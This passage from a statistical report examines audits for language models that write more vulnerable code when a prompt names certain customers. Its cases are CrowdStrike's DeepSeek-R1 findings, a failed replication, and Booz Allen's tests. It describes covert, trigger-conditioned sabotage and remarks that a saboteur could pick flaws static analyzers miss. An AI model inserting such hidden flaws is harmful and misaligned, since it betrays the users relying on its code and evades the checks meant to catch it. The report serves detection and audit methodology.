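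The reply is much stronger if CrowdStrike first pooled all the conditions that share a phrase. It would then have run eight tests, with only 0.4 false alarms expected, and three significant results would be hard to attribute to chance. The post doesn't say whether the company did this.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The simplest way to limit the familywise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each of 120 tests has a false alarm chance of 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 5 percent, however the tests are correlated.

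The p-value of the reconstructed Tibet result is 60 to 80 times the threshold. Counting only the 72 sensitive conditions raises the threshold to 0.0007, but the result still fails. Pairing the results by task gives a p-value of 0.002 at best, which is also too high. In that best case, the result would pass if CrowdStrike had also measured the baseline far more precisely than 250 completions allow, since $z$ would then be a little above 4.

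The Islamic State result might remain significant after correction for 121 comparisons. According to Slashdot's extract, R1 rejected 61 percent of requests for that group. If it rejected the same share of requests involving industrial control systems, about 97 of 250 completions remained. A rate of 42.1 percent among 97, against 19 percent among 250, gives $z$ = 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.00001. But the tasks that R1 agreed to do for the Islamic State may be riskier than the full set of 50.

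With CrowdStrike's 250 completions per condition, an uncorrected test has 59 percent power to detect a true rise from 19 to 27.2 percent. The Bonferroni correction cuts that to about 9 percent. If the baseline measured 19 percent, a condition would have to measure about 33 percent to pass the corrected threshold. Reaching 80 percent power with the correction takes about 1,010 completions per condition, or 122,000 for all 121 conditions, four times as many as CrowdStrike collected from R1.

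The number of completions needed per condition rises slowly with the number of conditions tested. The 120 comparisons need 2.4 times as many completions per condition as a single comparison, and 1,200 comparisons would need about 1,290 per condition. A longer list therefore increases the total number of completions mainly because every condition on it has to be sampled.

Holm's method is a refinement that never finds less than Bonferroni and keeps the same guarantee. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of code editing by language models, sets out the steps. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts them in order for as long as

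$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha}{m-k+1}$$

With 120 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/120, the second smallest below 0.05/119, and so on. The threshold can rise because, once the analyst has accepted one result as real, only 119 tests could still be false alarms. The analyst stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold and accepts no further results.

Holm's correction gains almost nothing over Bonferroni's in an audit with few triggers, since the threshold rises only from 0.00042 to 0.00045 after nine accepted results. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which compares methods for auditing language models for bias using datasets with planted effects, also finds that Holm flags almost the same cases as Bonferroni.

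### Benjamini-Hochberg

An auditor may be willing to accept a few false alarms as long as they make up a small share of the findings. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared real. The Benjamini-Hochberg method keeps it below a chosen level $q$, here 5 percent. The analyst again sorts the p-values, then finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

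and declares that result and every result ranked above it real. The search starts from the largest p-value, so a result can fail its own threshold and still be declared real because a lower-ranked one passes.

In the following invented example, nine of 120 conditions have moderately small p-values, from measured rates of roughly 30 to 32 percent. The tenth-smallest p-value and all larger ones each exceed their own threshold.

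| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Below the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.00042 | 0.00042 | no |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.00042 | 0.00083 | no |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.00042 | 0.00125 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.00043 | 0.00167 | yes |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.00043 | 0.00208 | no |
| 6 | 0.0026 | 0.00043 | 0.00250 | no |
| 7 | 0.0028 | 0.00044 | 0.00292 | yes |
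| 8 | 0.0032 | 0.00044 | 0.00333 | yes |
| 9 | 0.0036 | 0.00045 | 0.00375 | yes |
| 10 | 0.0150 | 0.00045 | 0.00417 | no |

No condition is significant under Bonferroni or Holm, because the smallest p-value is above 0.00042. Nine conditions are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, because the ninth-smallest p-value is below its threshold. If all 120 conditions were harmless, a cut-off of 0.0036 would produce an average of 120 × 0.0036 = 0.43 false alarms, which is just under 5 percent of the nine results the audit found below that cut-off.

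For the Tibet result to pass in the same way, at least 63 of the 120 conditions would need p-values of 0.026 or less. That could happen if R1 writes worse code for every sensitive topic, but CrowdStrike refers to "several" modifiers.

Benjamini-Hochberg has little advantage over Bonferroni when only one condition contains a trigger, as when a saboteur targets a single customer. That leaves one small p-value, and both methods use the same threshold for the smallest p-value. Benjamini-Hochberg helps when many conditions share an effect, as they might if a model had learned a general hostility toward certain groups.

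The 5 percent is also an average over many audits, and it depends on the p-values being right. With one shared baseline, most audits would have few or no false discoveries, and a few would have a great many. In the tests in *LLM GerryMandering*, Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects than the familywise methods did, but a much larger share of its flags were wrong.

### Which error rate suits which audit

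A familywise limit suits an audit that ends in an accusation. A false claim that a company's model sabotages customers in Tibet harms the company even if most other claims of this kind are true. Politicians can also repeat such claims. Uren recounts that the US congressman Darin LaHood cited CrowdStrike's research as showing that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security".

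Controlling the false discovery rate suits an audit that produces a list of conditions to investigate further. If a security team plans to inspect every flagged condition by hand, one wasted inspection in twenty adds little work, while a missed trigger may do serious harm. The team could even set $q$ at 10 or 20 percent, provided it says so and doesn't publish the list as findings.

Some statisticians would not correct for multiple comparisons at all in a design like CrowdStrike's. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that correction should not be required when a clinical trial compares several distinct treatments with one control group. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* reviewed 97 British trials and found that 34 had adjusted their sample size for multiple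 comparisons. Of those, 24 used Bonferroni and three used Dunnett's method, which is designed for a shared control group.

An auditor could make a similar argument. A Tibetan bank that wants to know whether R1 is safe for its own use has one question, so the number of other customers CrowdStrike asked about shouldn't matter to it. That seems right for someone who chose the question beforehand and reads the answer whatever it is. The argument fails for a reader who hears about Tibet because Tibet had a high rate. Most of the trials in the review also had only three arms, which gives two comparisons with a control rather than CrowdStrike's 120.

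### How studies of generated code correct

Recent studies of code from language models usually correct for multiple tests, but only within small groups. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) applies Bonferroni separately to each research question, with four or six tests in each. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) applies Holm to three comparisons per model. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compares the severity of flaws under four ways of prompting. It first tests whether the four differ at all, then compares pairs with a Bonferroni correction.

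Correcting within small groups of comparisons keeps the thresholds lenient, but it limits the chance of a false alarm only within each group, not across the whole study. If CrowdStrike had treated each of its 12 settings (counting "none") as a separate group with a 5 percent familywise limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in the study would have been up to 46 percent, assuming the groups were independent. An auditor who chooses the groups after seeing the results can make almost any comparison significant.

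In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest in size to CrowdStrike's. They removed one phrase or clause at a time from coding prompts, generated about 40,000 programs with three open models and examined up to 546 combinations of features. They first tested whether the vulnerability rate varied with each feature, applying a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across these tests. They tested a feature's individual values only if its first test was significant, again with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

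That order works well for effects spread over many conditions but poorly for a single trigger. Suppose each of the 121 conditions has 250 completions, and one condition has a rate of 27.2 percent while the other 120 have a rate of 19 percent. An overall test would detect the difference only about one time in six, because random variation among the 120 harmless conditions would obscure it.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also doesn't make up for a sample that is too small. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) used Bonferroni correction and claimed 80 percent power with as few as 15 completions per combination of model, flaw type and prompt style. Even without correction, a comparison of two groups that size has 80 percent power only for very large effects, such as a rise from 3.5 to about 46 percent. The paper's strongest attacks,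 which openly told the model to write insecure code, had effects that large, but a hidden trigger may have a smaller one.

Some studies account for both repeated tasks and multiple tests. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), on code repairs, averages its tasks within clusters before testing and then applies Holm's correction for multiple tests. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that correcting for clusters removed its finding about planted defects in code review. It first said only that a correction for multiple tests would weaken the finding further, and added the corrected values after a reviewer objected.

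### Using the shared baseline

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst possible relation between the tests, but in an audit with one baseline that relation is known. *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (2021) explains that comparing several groups with a common control gives the test statistics a known covariance, which Dunnett's method uses to calculate how large the largest of them is likely to be by chance. With equal sample sizes, any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, because half the variance of each difference comes from the shared baseline.

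For 120 comparisons, the threshold is $z$ = 3.34 (p ≈ 0.0008) with Dunnett's method and $z$ = 3.53 (p ≈ 0.0004) with Bonferroni's. Switching from Bonferroni's to Dunnett's reduces the number of completions needed per condition by 9 percent, from about 1,010 to 920. Hothorn and Kluxen (2019), in *Robust multiple comparisons against a control group with application in toxicology*, warn that Dunnett's method can exceed its stated error rate when the data are not normally distributed or the groups have unequal variances. Vulnerability rates near zero depart from both assumptions.

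A permutation test needs neither assumption, and it can handle the repeated tasks at the same time. The auditor proceeds as follows:

- For each of the 50 tasks, randomly reassign the labels of the 121 conditions, keeping the five completions in each block together.
- Recompute all 120 differences from the baseline and note the largest.
- Repeat this 10,000 times. The value that the largest difference exceeds in 5 percent of the shuffles is the threshold.

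If no phrase has any effect, the labels are arbitrary, and the audit's actual labeling is equivalent to one more random shuffle. A difference above the threshold is therefore significant after correcting for all 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike could run this permutation test on its existing data in minutes.

### Three ways to need fewer completions

An auditor who wants 80 percent power to detect a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent, with a familywise error rate of at most 5 percent, can use fewer than 122,000 completions by testing fewer hypotheses. The auditor can pool the 12 conditions that mention Tibet and compare them with the same 12 settings without a geopolitical phrase, which also removes any effect of the settings. Doing this for all eight phrases takes eight tests, each at a threshold of 0.006. If completions were independent, each test could detect a rise of about 3.8 points with 80 percent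 power, whereas a test of a single condition at the Bonferroni threshold for 120 tests would need a rise of about 17 points.

Pooling can hide a rise that occurs in only one condition. If the model inserts flaws only for industrial control systems in Tibet, a rise of 8.2 points in that condition becomes 0.7 points in the pool, and the audit will miss it. Pooling also adds no new tasks. If the correlation between a task's flaw rates in the two conditions is 0.8, as in one of the cases calculated for CrowdStrike's design, the smallest detectable rise across coding tasks in general is about 10 points with 50 tasks, however many conditions the auditor pools.

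The auditor must also name the groups before seeing any results, ideally in a dated public plan. An auditor who sees the results first can always find a group that contains the high values. Topics that are politically sensitive in China are a natural group, and CrowdStrike may well have had them in mind from the start, but its post does not describe a plan.

A second way to save is to enlarge the baseline, which every comparison uses. With $n_0$ baseline completions and $n$ in each of $K$ other conditions, the variance of each difference is proportional to $1/n_0 + 1/n$, and the total cost is $n_0 + Kn$. One more baseline completion lowers the variance by $1/n_0^2$. Spending the same on the other conditions gives each of them $1/K$ of a completion and lowers the variance by $1/(Kn^2)$. The best division makes these equal, so

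$$n_0 = \sqrt{K}\,n$$

*Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) credits Dunnett with showing that equal group sizes are inefficient when many conditions are compared with one baseline, and *When and How to Pilot* (2026) derives the same rule for experiments in general. For 120 conditions, the baseline should be about 11 times as large as each of the others. About 510 completions per condition and 5,600 for the baseline are then enough, for a total of 67,000. The larger baseline also makes it much less likely that many false alarms occur together, because it lowers the correlation between comparisons from 0.5 to 0.08. At that correlation, Dunnett's method has almost no advantage over Bonferroni.

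The third way is to screen all conditions with a small sample and retest the most suspicious ones with new data. An auditor could take CrowdStrike's 30,250 completions as the screen, pick the ten conditions with the highest rates, and draw about 700 new completions for each of them and for the baseline. The final test uses only the new completions and covers ten comparisons, so its threshold is 0.005 instead of 0.0004. The two stages together use about 38,000 completions.

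Either stage can miss a trigger. If the other conditions all have a true rate of 19 percent, the tenth highest measured rate among them in the screen will be about 22.5 percent. A trigger with a true rate of 27.2 percent then gets into the top ten about 95 percent of the time. With 80 percent power in the second stage, the overall power is about 76 percent. But harmless conditions probably differ somewhat in their true rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, more harmless conditions will have high measured rates, so the trigger will reach the top ten less often and the overall power will fall to about 66 percent.

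The table compares these designs for a true rise from 19 to 27.2 percent. All values are this report's own calculations and assume independent completions. The pooled design also assumes that the rise is the same in all 12 settings.

| Design | Completions per condition | Total | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's sample, Bonferroni | 250 | 30,250 | 9% |
| Equal samples, Bonferroni | 1,010 | 122,000 | 80% |
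| Baseline 11 times larger | 510 (baseline 5,600) | 67,000 | 80% |
| Screen, then confirm the top ten | 250, then 700 for ten and the baseline | 38,000 | 66–76% |
| Pool 12 settings per phrase | 250 | 30,250 | over 99% |

An auditor can combine these approaches. Pooling by phrase is the best place to start for a political bias like the one CrowdStrike suspected. Screening suits an audit with no prior suspicion, because it looks at each condition separately and still requires only a quarter more samples than CrowdStrike's original run.

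### Why the most suspicious condition looks worse than it is

The confirmation stage needs a fresh sample because the screening sample exaggerates the rates of the conditions it selects. A measured rate is the true rate plus sampling error, and the conditions at the top of a long list tend to have both a high true rate and an upward error. In the harmless audit, where all 120 conditions have a true rate of 19 percent, the top condition's measured rate is about 6 points higher purely by chance.

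A strict threshold makes the overestimation of real effects worse. With 250 completions per condition, a true rise of 8.2 points passes the Bonferroni threshold only in samples that happen to overstate it, and the measured rise in those samples averages about 15 points, nearly double the true value. Correcting for multiple tests limits how often an auditor reports a false alarm, but it does not correct these overestimates.

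If a team trying to repeat the finding assumed the true rise was 15 points, it would calculate that a single comparison needs about 135 completions per condition for 80 percent power. That sample would give only about 36 percent power to detect the true rise of 8.2 points. The team would most likely find no significant difference and might conclude that the original result was false.

If the auditor can't collect a fresh sample, wider confidence intervals give some protection. When Benjamini-Hochberg selects nine of 120 conditions, the matching intervals have a level of 1 − 9 × 0.05/120, or 99.6 percent. They are about one and a half times as wide as the usual 95 percent intervals, but they are still centered on the inflated estimate. New completions for the selected conditions give an estimate without the inflation, provided the auditor reports it whether or not it is significant.

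## A failed replication with a baseline of 85 percent

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and failed. They worked with the researcher Neel Nanda in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, and described the attempt in a forum post, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. The post probably dates from 2026, since Kroiz's forum page lists it after a report from 1 January of that year. Their null result is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding because they drew few completions per condition and their judge labeled 85 percent of R1's baseline programs vulnerable, compared with 19 percent for CrowdStrike's judge.

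### Four attempts

In their first attempt, Kroiz and Singh followed CrowdStrike's method on a smaller scale. They tested two of CrowdStrike's prominent trigger phrases and a control phrase, running 20 tasks five times with each. This gave 100 completions per condition, compared with CrowdStrike's 250. A language model graded every program from 1 to 5. In the second attempt, the grading model answered a yes-or-no question about one flaw, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input runs as a database command.

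The third attempt tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. Kroiz and Singh used problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and their own problems in the style of SWE-bench, a test of software repair. R1 solved them normally, even when the prompt was far more hostile to the Chinese Communist Party than CrowdStrike's had been. For the fourth attempt, they ran the two triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests by Meta and CrowdStrike that is scored by static analysis. In all three security tests, they saw no "noticeable differences" between the triggers and the control. They put data online, but the post gives no rate for any condition.

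Kroiz and Singh acknowledged that their approach might be to blame for the failed replication. CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and they had no security background to help them write instructions for a judge.

Comparing refusals is a quick way to check whether the two teams were running the same test. CrowdStrike found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time. In the SWE-bench-style problems, Kroiz and Singh saw refusals only after they described the customer as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". At a 45 percent refusal rate, R1 would answer ten requests in a row without refusing about once in 400 tries (own arithmetic, as are the other unsourced calculations in this section). Those problems used a longer and different prompt, which may explain the difference. Still, a team repeating CrowdStrike's audit could check refusals first,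 since that takes ten completions rather than hundreds.

### The grader or the model

A reader found the 85 percent figure in a chart among the data and mentioned it in the comments on *Unsuccessful attempt*. Kroiz explained that anything the judge graded 3 or higher counted as vulnerable. He thought the tasks might be too hard or the judge's instructions poor, and said he had tried several variants of both without success.

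The reader's first guess was also that the tasks were too hard, or that the judge was raising false alarms. But after reading R1's baseline answers, the reader agreed with the judge, commenting that R1 was "producing wildly insecure code all the time". The reader still wanted a separate rubric for each task, and Kroiz replied that the yes-or-no questions had been essentially that. In the end, the reader accepted the method and the baseline, and added that trigger words might make R1 slightly worse.

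Nobody in the thread measured the judge's accuracy. An expert could largely settle whether the 85 percent baseline is accurate by labeling 20 random baseline programs. The expert would find about 17 vulnerable if the judge was right, and about 4 if R1's true rate on these tasks was 19 percent.

The two baselines don't necessarily conflict. CrowdStrike doesn't state which scores on its five-point scale it counted as vulnerable, and a cut-off of 4 would give a lower rate than a cut-off of 3. The two audits also used different tasks. In *SecDrift*, two static analyzers flagged 6 of R1's 327 programs, or 1.8 percent, though R1 returned code for only 43 percent of the prompts. So three audits put the same model's vulnerability rate at about 2, 19 and 85 percent. The rate depends on the tasks and the judge as well as the model, so comparing it across audits means very little.

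### How a judge's errors shrink a difference

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of vulnerable programs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of secure programs that it passes. If a condition's true vulnerability rate is $p$, the judge flags the vulnerable programs it catches plus the secure ones it gets wrong, so the measured rate is

$$r = p\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-p)(1-\mathrm{Sp}) = (1-\mathrm{Sp}) + p\,(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)$$

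The first term on the right is the same in every condition if the judge is equally accurate in all of them. It cancels when the auditor subtracts one rate from another:

$$r_2 - r_1 = (p_2 - p_1)(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)$$

The factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses at random. No sample is large enough to make up for a factor of 0.

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 91 percent, so the factor is 0.82. A true rise from 19 to 27.2 percent is then measured as a rise from 24.6 to 31.3 percent, or 6.7 points instead of 8.2. The measured rates are also closer to 50 percent, where sampling noise is greater. A single comparison therefore needs about 700 completions per condition for 80 percent power, instead of 414.

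That example treats CrowdStrike's percentages as true rates, but they are the rates its judge measured. Working backward with the same 91 percent figures gives true rates of 12.2 and 22.2 percent, a rise of 10 points. The published numbers therefore already include the shrinkage, and a team with the same judge would still need 414 completions. Correcting the rates makes the estimate more accurate but adds no power, because it increases the standard error by the same factor as the rise.

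If the grader was at fault in the replication and turned a true rate of 19 percent into a measured 85 percent, the formula implies that it flagged at least 81 percent of the secure programs. Its factor would then be at most 0.19, so a true rise of 8.2 points would be measured as at most 1.5 points. Detecting a 1.5-point rise takes about 8,300 completions per condition, and Kroiz and Singh had 100.

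### CrowdStrike's check of its judge

CrowdStrike had one human annotator score 85 randomly selected responses. Measured against those scores, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. CrowdStrike called the judge "reasonably reliable". F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable.

CrowdStrike didn't publish the sensitivity or specificity, but its two figures nearly determine them. An accuracy of 91 percent on 85 responses means 77 correct labels and 8 errors. If $TP$ is the number of vulnerable programs that the judge caught, then

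$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 8}$$

which rounds to 0.89 only if $TP$ is between 31 and 34. Adding the vulnerable programs that the judge missed, anywhere from none to eight, gives 31 to 42 vulnerable programs out of 85. That is 36 to 49 percent of the sample.

This is surprisingly high, since 85 programs from R1's baseline should include about 16 vulnerable ones. CrowdStrike may have drawn the sample from several models and all conditions, some of them much worse than R1 at baseline. If so, the 91 percent applies to a mixture of models, and the judge's accuracy on R1's code alone could be different. CrowdStrike may also have averaged the F1 score over vulnerable and secure programs, but that would still put the vulnerable share at 25 percent or more.

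However the eight errors split between missed flaws and false alarms, the factor $\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$ is between 0.79 and 0.85, so 0.82 is a fair guess. The split matters more for the rates themselves. R1's true baseline rate would be about 24 percent if all eight errors were missed flaws, and about 4 percent if all eight were false alarms.

Sampling error adds to this. With 85 responses, the 95 percent interval is about 83 to 95 percent for the accuracy and roughly 0.68 to 0.93 for the factor. A measured rise of 8.2 points could therefore reflect a true rise of 9 to 12 points. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within 5 points requires about 140 vulnerable programs. If 19 percent of programs are vulnerable, finding that many means labeling about 730.

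The annotator can also be wrong. In *SecDrift*, two reviewers independently labeled 90 programs and agreed on 75. All 15 disagreements were over whether a program was secure, and they clustered in borderline cases, such as passwords hashed with a salt but with a fast algorithm.

### Errors that differ between conditions

So far we have assumed that the judge is equally accurate in every condition. Its errors then make real differences harder to detect, but they don't make false alarms more likely. If two conditions have the same true rate, their measured rates are also the same on average, so the false alarm rate stays at 5 percent.

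A judge whose accuracy depends on the condition is more dangerous. Suppose R1's true rate is 19 percent with and without the Tibet phrase, and the judge's sensitivity is 91 percent throughout. Its specificity is 91 percent at baseline but falls to 83 percent when it is told that the program is for a customer in Tibet, perhaps because it grades more strictly when customers seem likely to face more attacks. The measured rate then rises from 24.6 to 31.1 percent. A real rise of 8.2 points would produce almost the same result with a judge whose accuracy stayed constant, and a larger sample would only make the false finding more statistically significant.

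Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, encountered errors of this kind when they gave warnings from static analyzers to models that were writing code. The share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. But when they scored security separately from the analyzers, using a language model judge they had validated against human labels, only 2 of the 12 showed a significant gain. Some programs no longer triggered a warning but were still insecure, so the analyzers missed more flaws in the guided code than in the unguided code.

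The judge in a sampling audit should therefore see the task and the program but not the trigger. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether its judge saw the system prompt. Removing the prompt may not be enough, because the program itself can reveal the condition. For example, the web application from CrowdStrike's follow-up was titled "Uyghurs Unchained". An auditor would have to replace such names in page titles, comments and variables before grading.

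An auditor can test whether the trigger biases a judge by having the judge grade the same baseline programs with and without the Tibet phrase in the description of the customer. The code is identical, so any systematic change in the grades comes from the judge.

A static analyzer ignores the customer, but some conditions may produce more of the flaws it can't detect. *SecDrift* checked for this by manually reviewing programs from categories where the analyzers had found nothing. Reviewers found missed flaws in 8 of 29 baseline programs, 10 of 29 with only the industry's vocabulary, and 6 of 32 with the full industry context. These counts show no sign of a hidden rise, but *SecDrift* notes that they are far too small to support a conclusion.

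### Less room to get worse

If the judge was right that R1 wrote vulnerable code 85 percent of the time, the replication had another problem, because a trigger could raise that rate by at most 15 percentage points.

How much a trigger would add depends on how it works. A common assumption is that it multiplies the odds of a flaw by the same factor at any baseline. CrowdStrike's rates correspond to odds of 0.235 and 0.374, an odds ratio of 1.59. At 85 percent the odds are 5.67, and multiplying them by 1.59 gives 9.03, a rate of 90 percent. Detecting that 5-point rise with 80 percent power takes about 680 completions per condition, compared with 414 at CrowdStrike's rates.

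Alternatively, the trigger may make a fixed share of otherwise secure programs vulnerable. An increase from 19 to 27.2 percent means that this happens to about one secure program in ten. From a baseline of 85 percent, the same trigger would add only 1.5 points, and detecting that increase would again require about 8,300 completions.

The average can also hide tasks where the flaw rate cannot rise. Suppose that R1 always wrote a flaw in 15 of the 20 tasks and did so 40 percent of the time in the other five. The overall rate would be 85 percent, but a trigger could raise the rate in only five tasks, and an odds ratio of 1.59 would raise the overall rate by 3 points instead of 5. In one *SecDrift* task, which involved loading stored data, the analyzers flagged all 25 baseline programs, so the rate could not rise. In six of the other eight tasks, the analyzers gave no warnings in any condition.

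An auditor who finds a baseline this high in a pilot can replace the tasks that always fail. Kroiz and Singh could recount their existing grades with 4 or 5 as the cut-off, or compare average grades.

### Analyzers, language models and rubrics

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) has the most useful figures on static analyzers. Reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for one specific weakness, and found 39 percent vulnerable. The analyzer CodeQL caught 34 percent of the vulnerable programs, and 67 percent of its flags were correct. The analyzer Semgrep caught 54 percent, and 52 percent of its flags were correct. Each tool's specificity can be calculated from these two figures and the 39 percent.

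The table shows how the errors would affect an audit of a true rise from 19 to 27.2 percent. The last two columns are this report's calculations for a single comparison with 80 percent power, assuming that each judge is equally accurate in both conditions.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rates | Completions per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 19.0% and 27.2% | 414 |
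| Language model, as assumed above | 91% | 91% | 24.6% and 31.3% | about 700 |
| CodeQL and Semgrep both flag | 30% | 94% | 10.6% and 12.6% | about 4,200 |
| CodeQL | 34% | 89% | 15.1% and 17.0% | about 5,800 |
| Semgrep | 54% | 68% | 36.1% and 37.9% | about 11,100 |

Semgrep's overall pass rate was the closest to the reviewers', at 60 percent of programs against their 61 percent, but only because its many misses and many false alarms balanced out. The CodeQL row may overstate CodeQL's accuracy, because Firouzi and Ghafari also report that CodeQL agreed with the reviewers on 61 percent of programs, while its other figures imply 68 percent.

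Analyzers do even worse on flaws that have no recognizable pattern in the code. Lunghi and colleagues found that the analyzers flagged at most 5.6 percent of the working but insecure programs on SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with many such flaws. In *SecDrift*'s hand-checked sample, 14 of 15 programs that displayed user input on a web page had a flaw that both analyzers missed. A saboteur who tested the model against common analyzers could choose flaws of this kind.

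Language models do much better in recent comparisons. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports an accuracy of 95.5 percent for a small model fine-tuned as a judge, compared with 50.2 percent for CodeQL and 60.9 percent for a tool called ICD on the same dataset. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) compared judges on 100 Python programs and found that a language model agreed closely with human labels, while the analyzer Bandit agreed much less.

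Accuracy on one dataset may not carry over to another. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) used a newer copy of the programming site Stack Overflow to retest a tool that finds insecure code there. The tool's accuracy fell from 89 to 32 percent and its precision from 91 to 11 percent. It still caught 87 percent of the insecure code, but false alarms far outnumbered correct flags. An auditor therefore has to check the judge on programs from the audit itself.

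A rubric for each task makes the judge's question easier. For a function that looks up a user by name, the commenter on Kroiz and Singh's post would pass code that sends the name to the database separately from the command, and fail code that pastes it into the command. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) tested a judge on a similarly narrow question, whether a reported flaw matched a known one, and the judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 reports. Narrow questions also help human reviewers. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers, who looked for one named weakness per program, reached a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while *SecDrift*'s reached 0.62. But a judge with a rubric for SQL injection will pass a program that leaks passwords in some other way.

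### What the null results rule out

Kroiz and Singh's finding of "no noticeable differences" leaves open how large a difference they could have noticed. Suppose that, in the first attempt, the judge flagged exactly 85 of 100 programs under both a trigger and the control. If completions are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from −9.9 to +9.9 points. That interval includes no effect, the 5-point rise expected from CrowdStrike's odds ratio, and the full 8.2-point rise CrowdStrike observed.

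The odds ratios lead to the same answer. The interval would run from 0.46 to 2.2 in the replication, and it runs from 1.05 to 2.4 in CrowdStrike's data. The two estimates would differ by about one standard error, so the studies don't contradict each other. However, the first attempt is evidence against a trigger strong enough to push the rate above 95 percent.

With 100 completions per condition, the test had about 19 percent power to detect a rise from 85 to 90 percent. It would have had 28 percent power to detect CrowdStrike's rise from a baseline of 19 percent. The high baseline reduced the power, but the sample was too small at either baseline.

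The fourth attempt had about 9 percent power to detect CrowdStrike's rise if its judge, a static analyzer, was as accurate as CodeQL in Firouzi and Ghafari's test. The attempt looks stronger on sample size alone, since a perfect judge would have given it 64 percent power. Both figures assume that the 282 samples were completions per condition.

*SecDrift* is a better example of how to report a null result because it gives the counts, the intervals and a minimum detectable effect of about 9 points per sector. The analyzers flagged 14.0 percent of the baseline programs and 11.4 percent of those with an industry context. Again treating completions as independent, the 95 percent interval for the change in the rate of analyzer warnings runs from −7.3 to +2.0 points. This seems to exclude a worrying rise in warnings, but not necessarily in vulnerabilities. If these analyzers shrink differences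 to about 23 percent of their true size, as CodeQL did, a measured rise of 2 points corresponds to a true rise of almost 9 points, slightly more than the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

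## Booz Allen's test of five models, with refusals and few completions per condition

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defense contractor Booz Allen, reports an effect like CrowdStrike's in newer models. Booz Allen found that the coding model Qwen3-Coder produced 130 percent more vulnerabilities when the prompt named a US federal agency as the customer. That result could be real, but Booz Allen hasn't published the counts needed to check it. The smaller changes it reports for three other models are well within what chance would produce at the likely sample sizes.

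### How Booz Allen set up the test

The study arose from work for a commercial customer who wanted to use Chinese models for coding. In a webinar transcribed on the web page *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, Booz Allen's staff say they noticed odd behavior in one model's code and designed an experiment to see whether it was a one-off. In May 2026 they tested four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

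The technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?* lists eight tasks. Four ask for a new program, such as a payment page or an internal admin console, and three ask for a new feature in existing code. The last asks the model to find ten vulnerabilities Booz Allen planted in a program of about 700 lines. The system prompt was CrowdStrike's "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", followed by one of 27 endings, which Booz Allen calls triggers. One ending was blank. The others included "for a United States federal agency", "for a Falun Gong organization" and four that named harmless customers, such as a local restaurant, and could serve as negative controls. Booz Allen ran the prompts in English and Mandarin but has published findings only for English.

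Some experiments replaced the one-line ending with one of five longer personas. The American persona works for a defense contractor and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code", while the neutral persona gets no security guidance. Comparing those two would confound nationality with an instruction to write secure code. The headline result probably avoids this problem, because the appendix labels it a comparison of the baseline with the federal agency trigger.

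The vulnerability scores came from static analysis, pattern matching and a language model. A source at the company told Fox News that the flaws included hardcoded passwords, outdated encryption and openings for SQL injection. When the prompt named a federal agency, the score rose by 130 percent for Qwen3-Coder, 20 percent for MiniMax and 5 percent for DeepSeek. It did not change for Kimi and fell by 18 percent for Claude. The example prompt printed with these figures is a request for the admin console.

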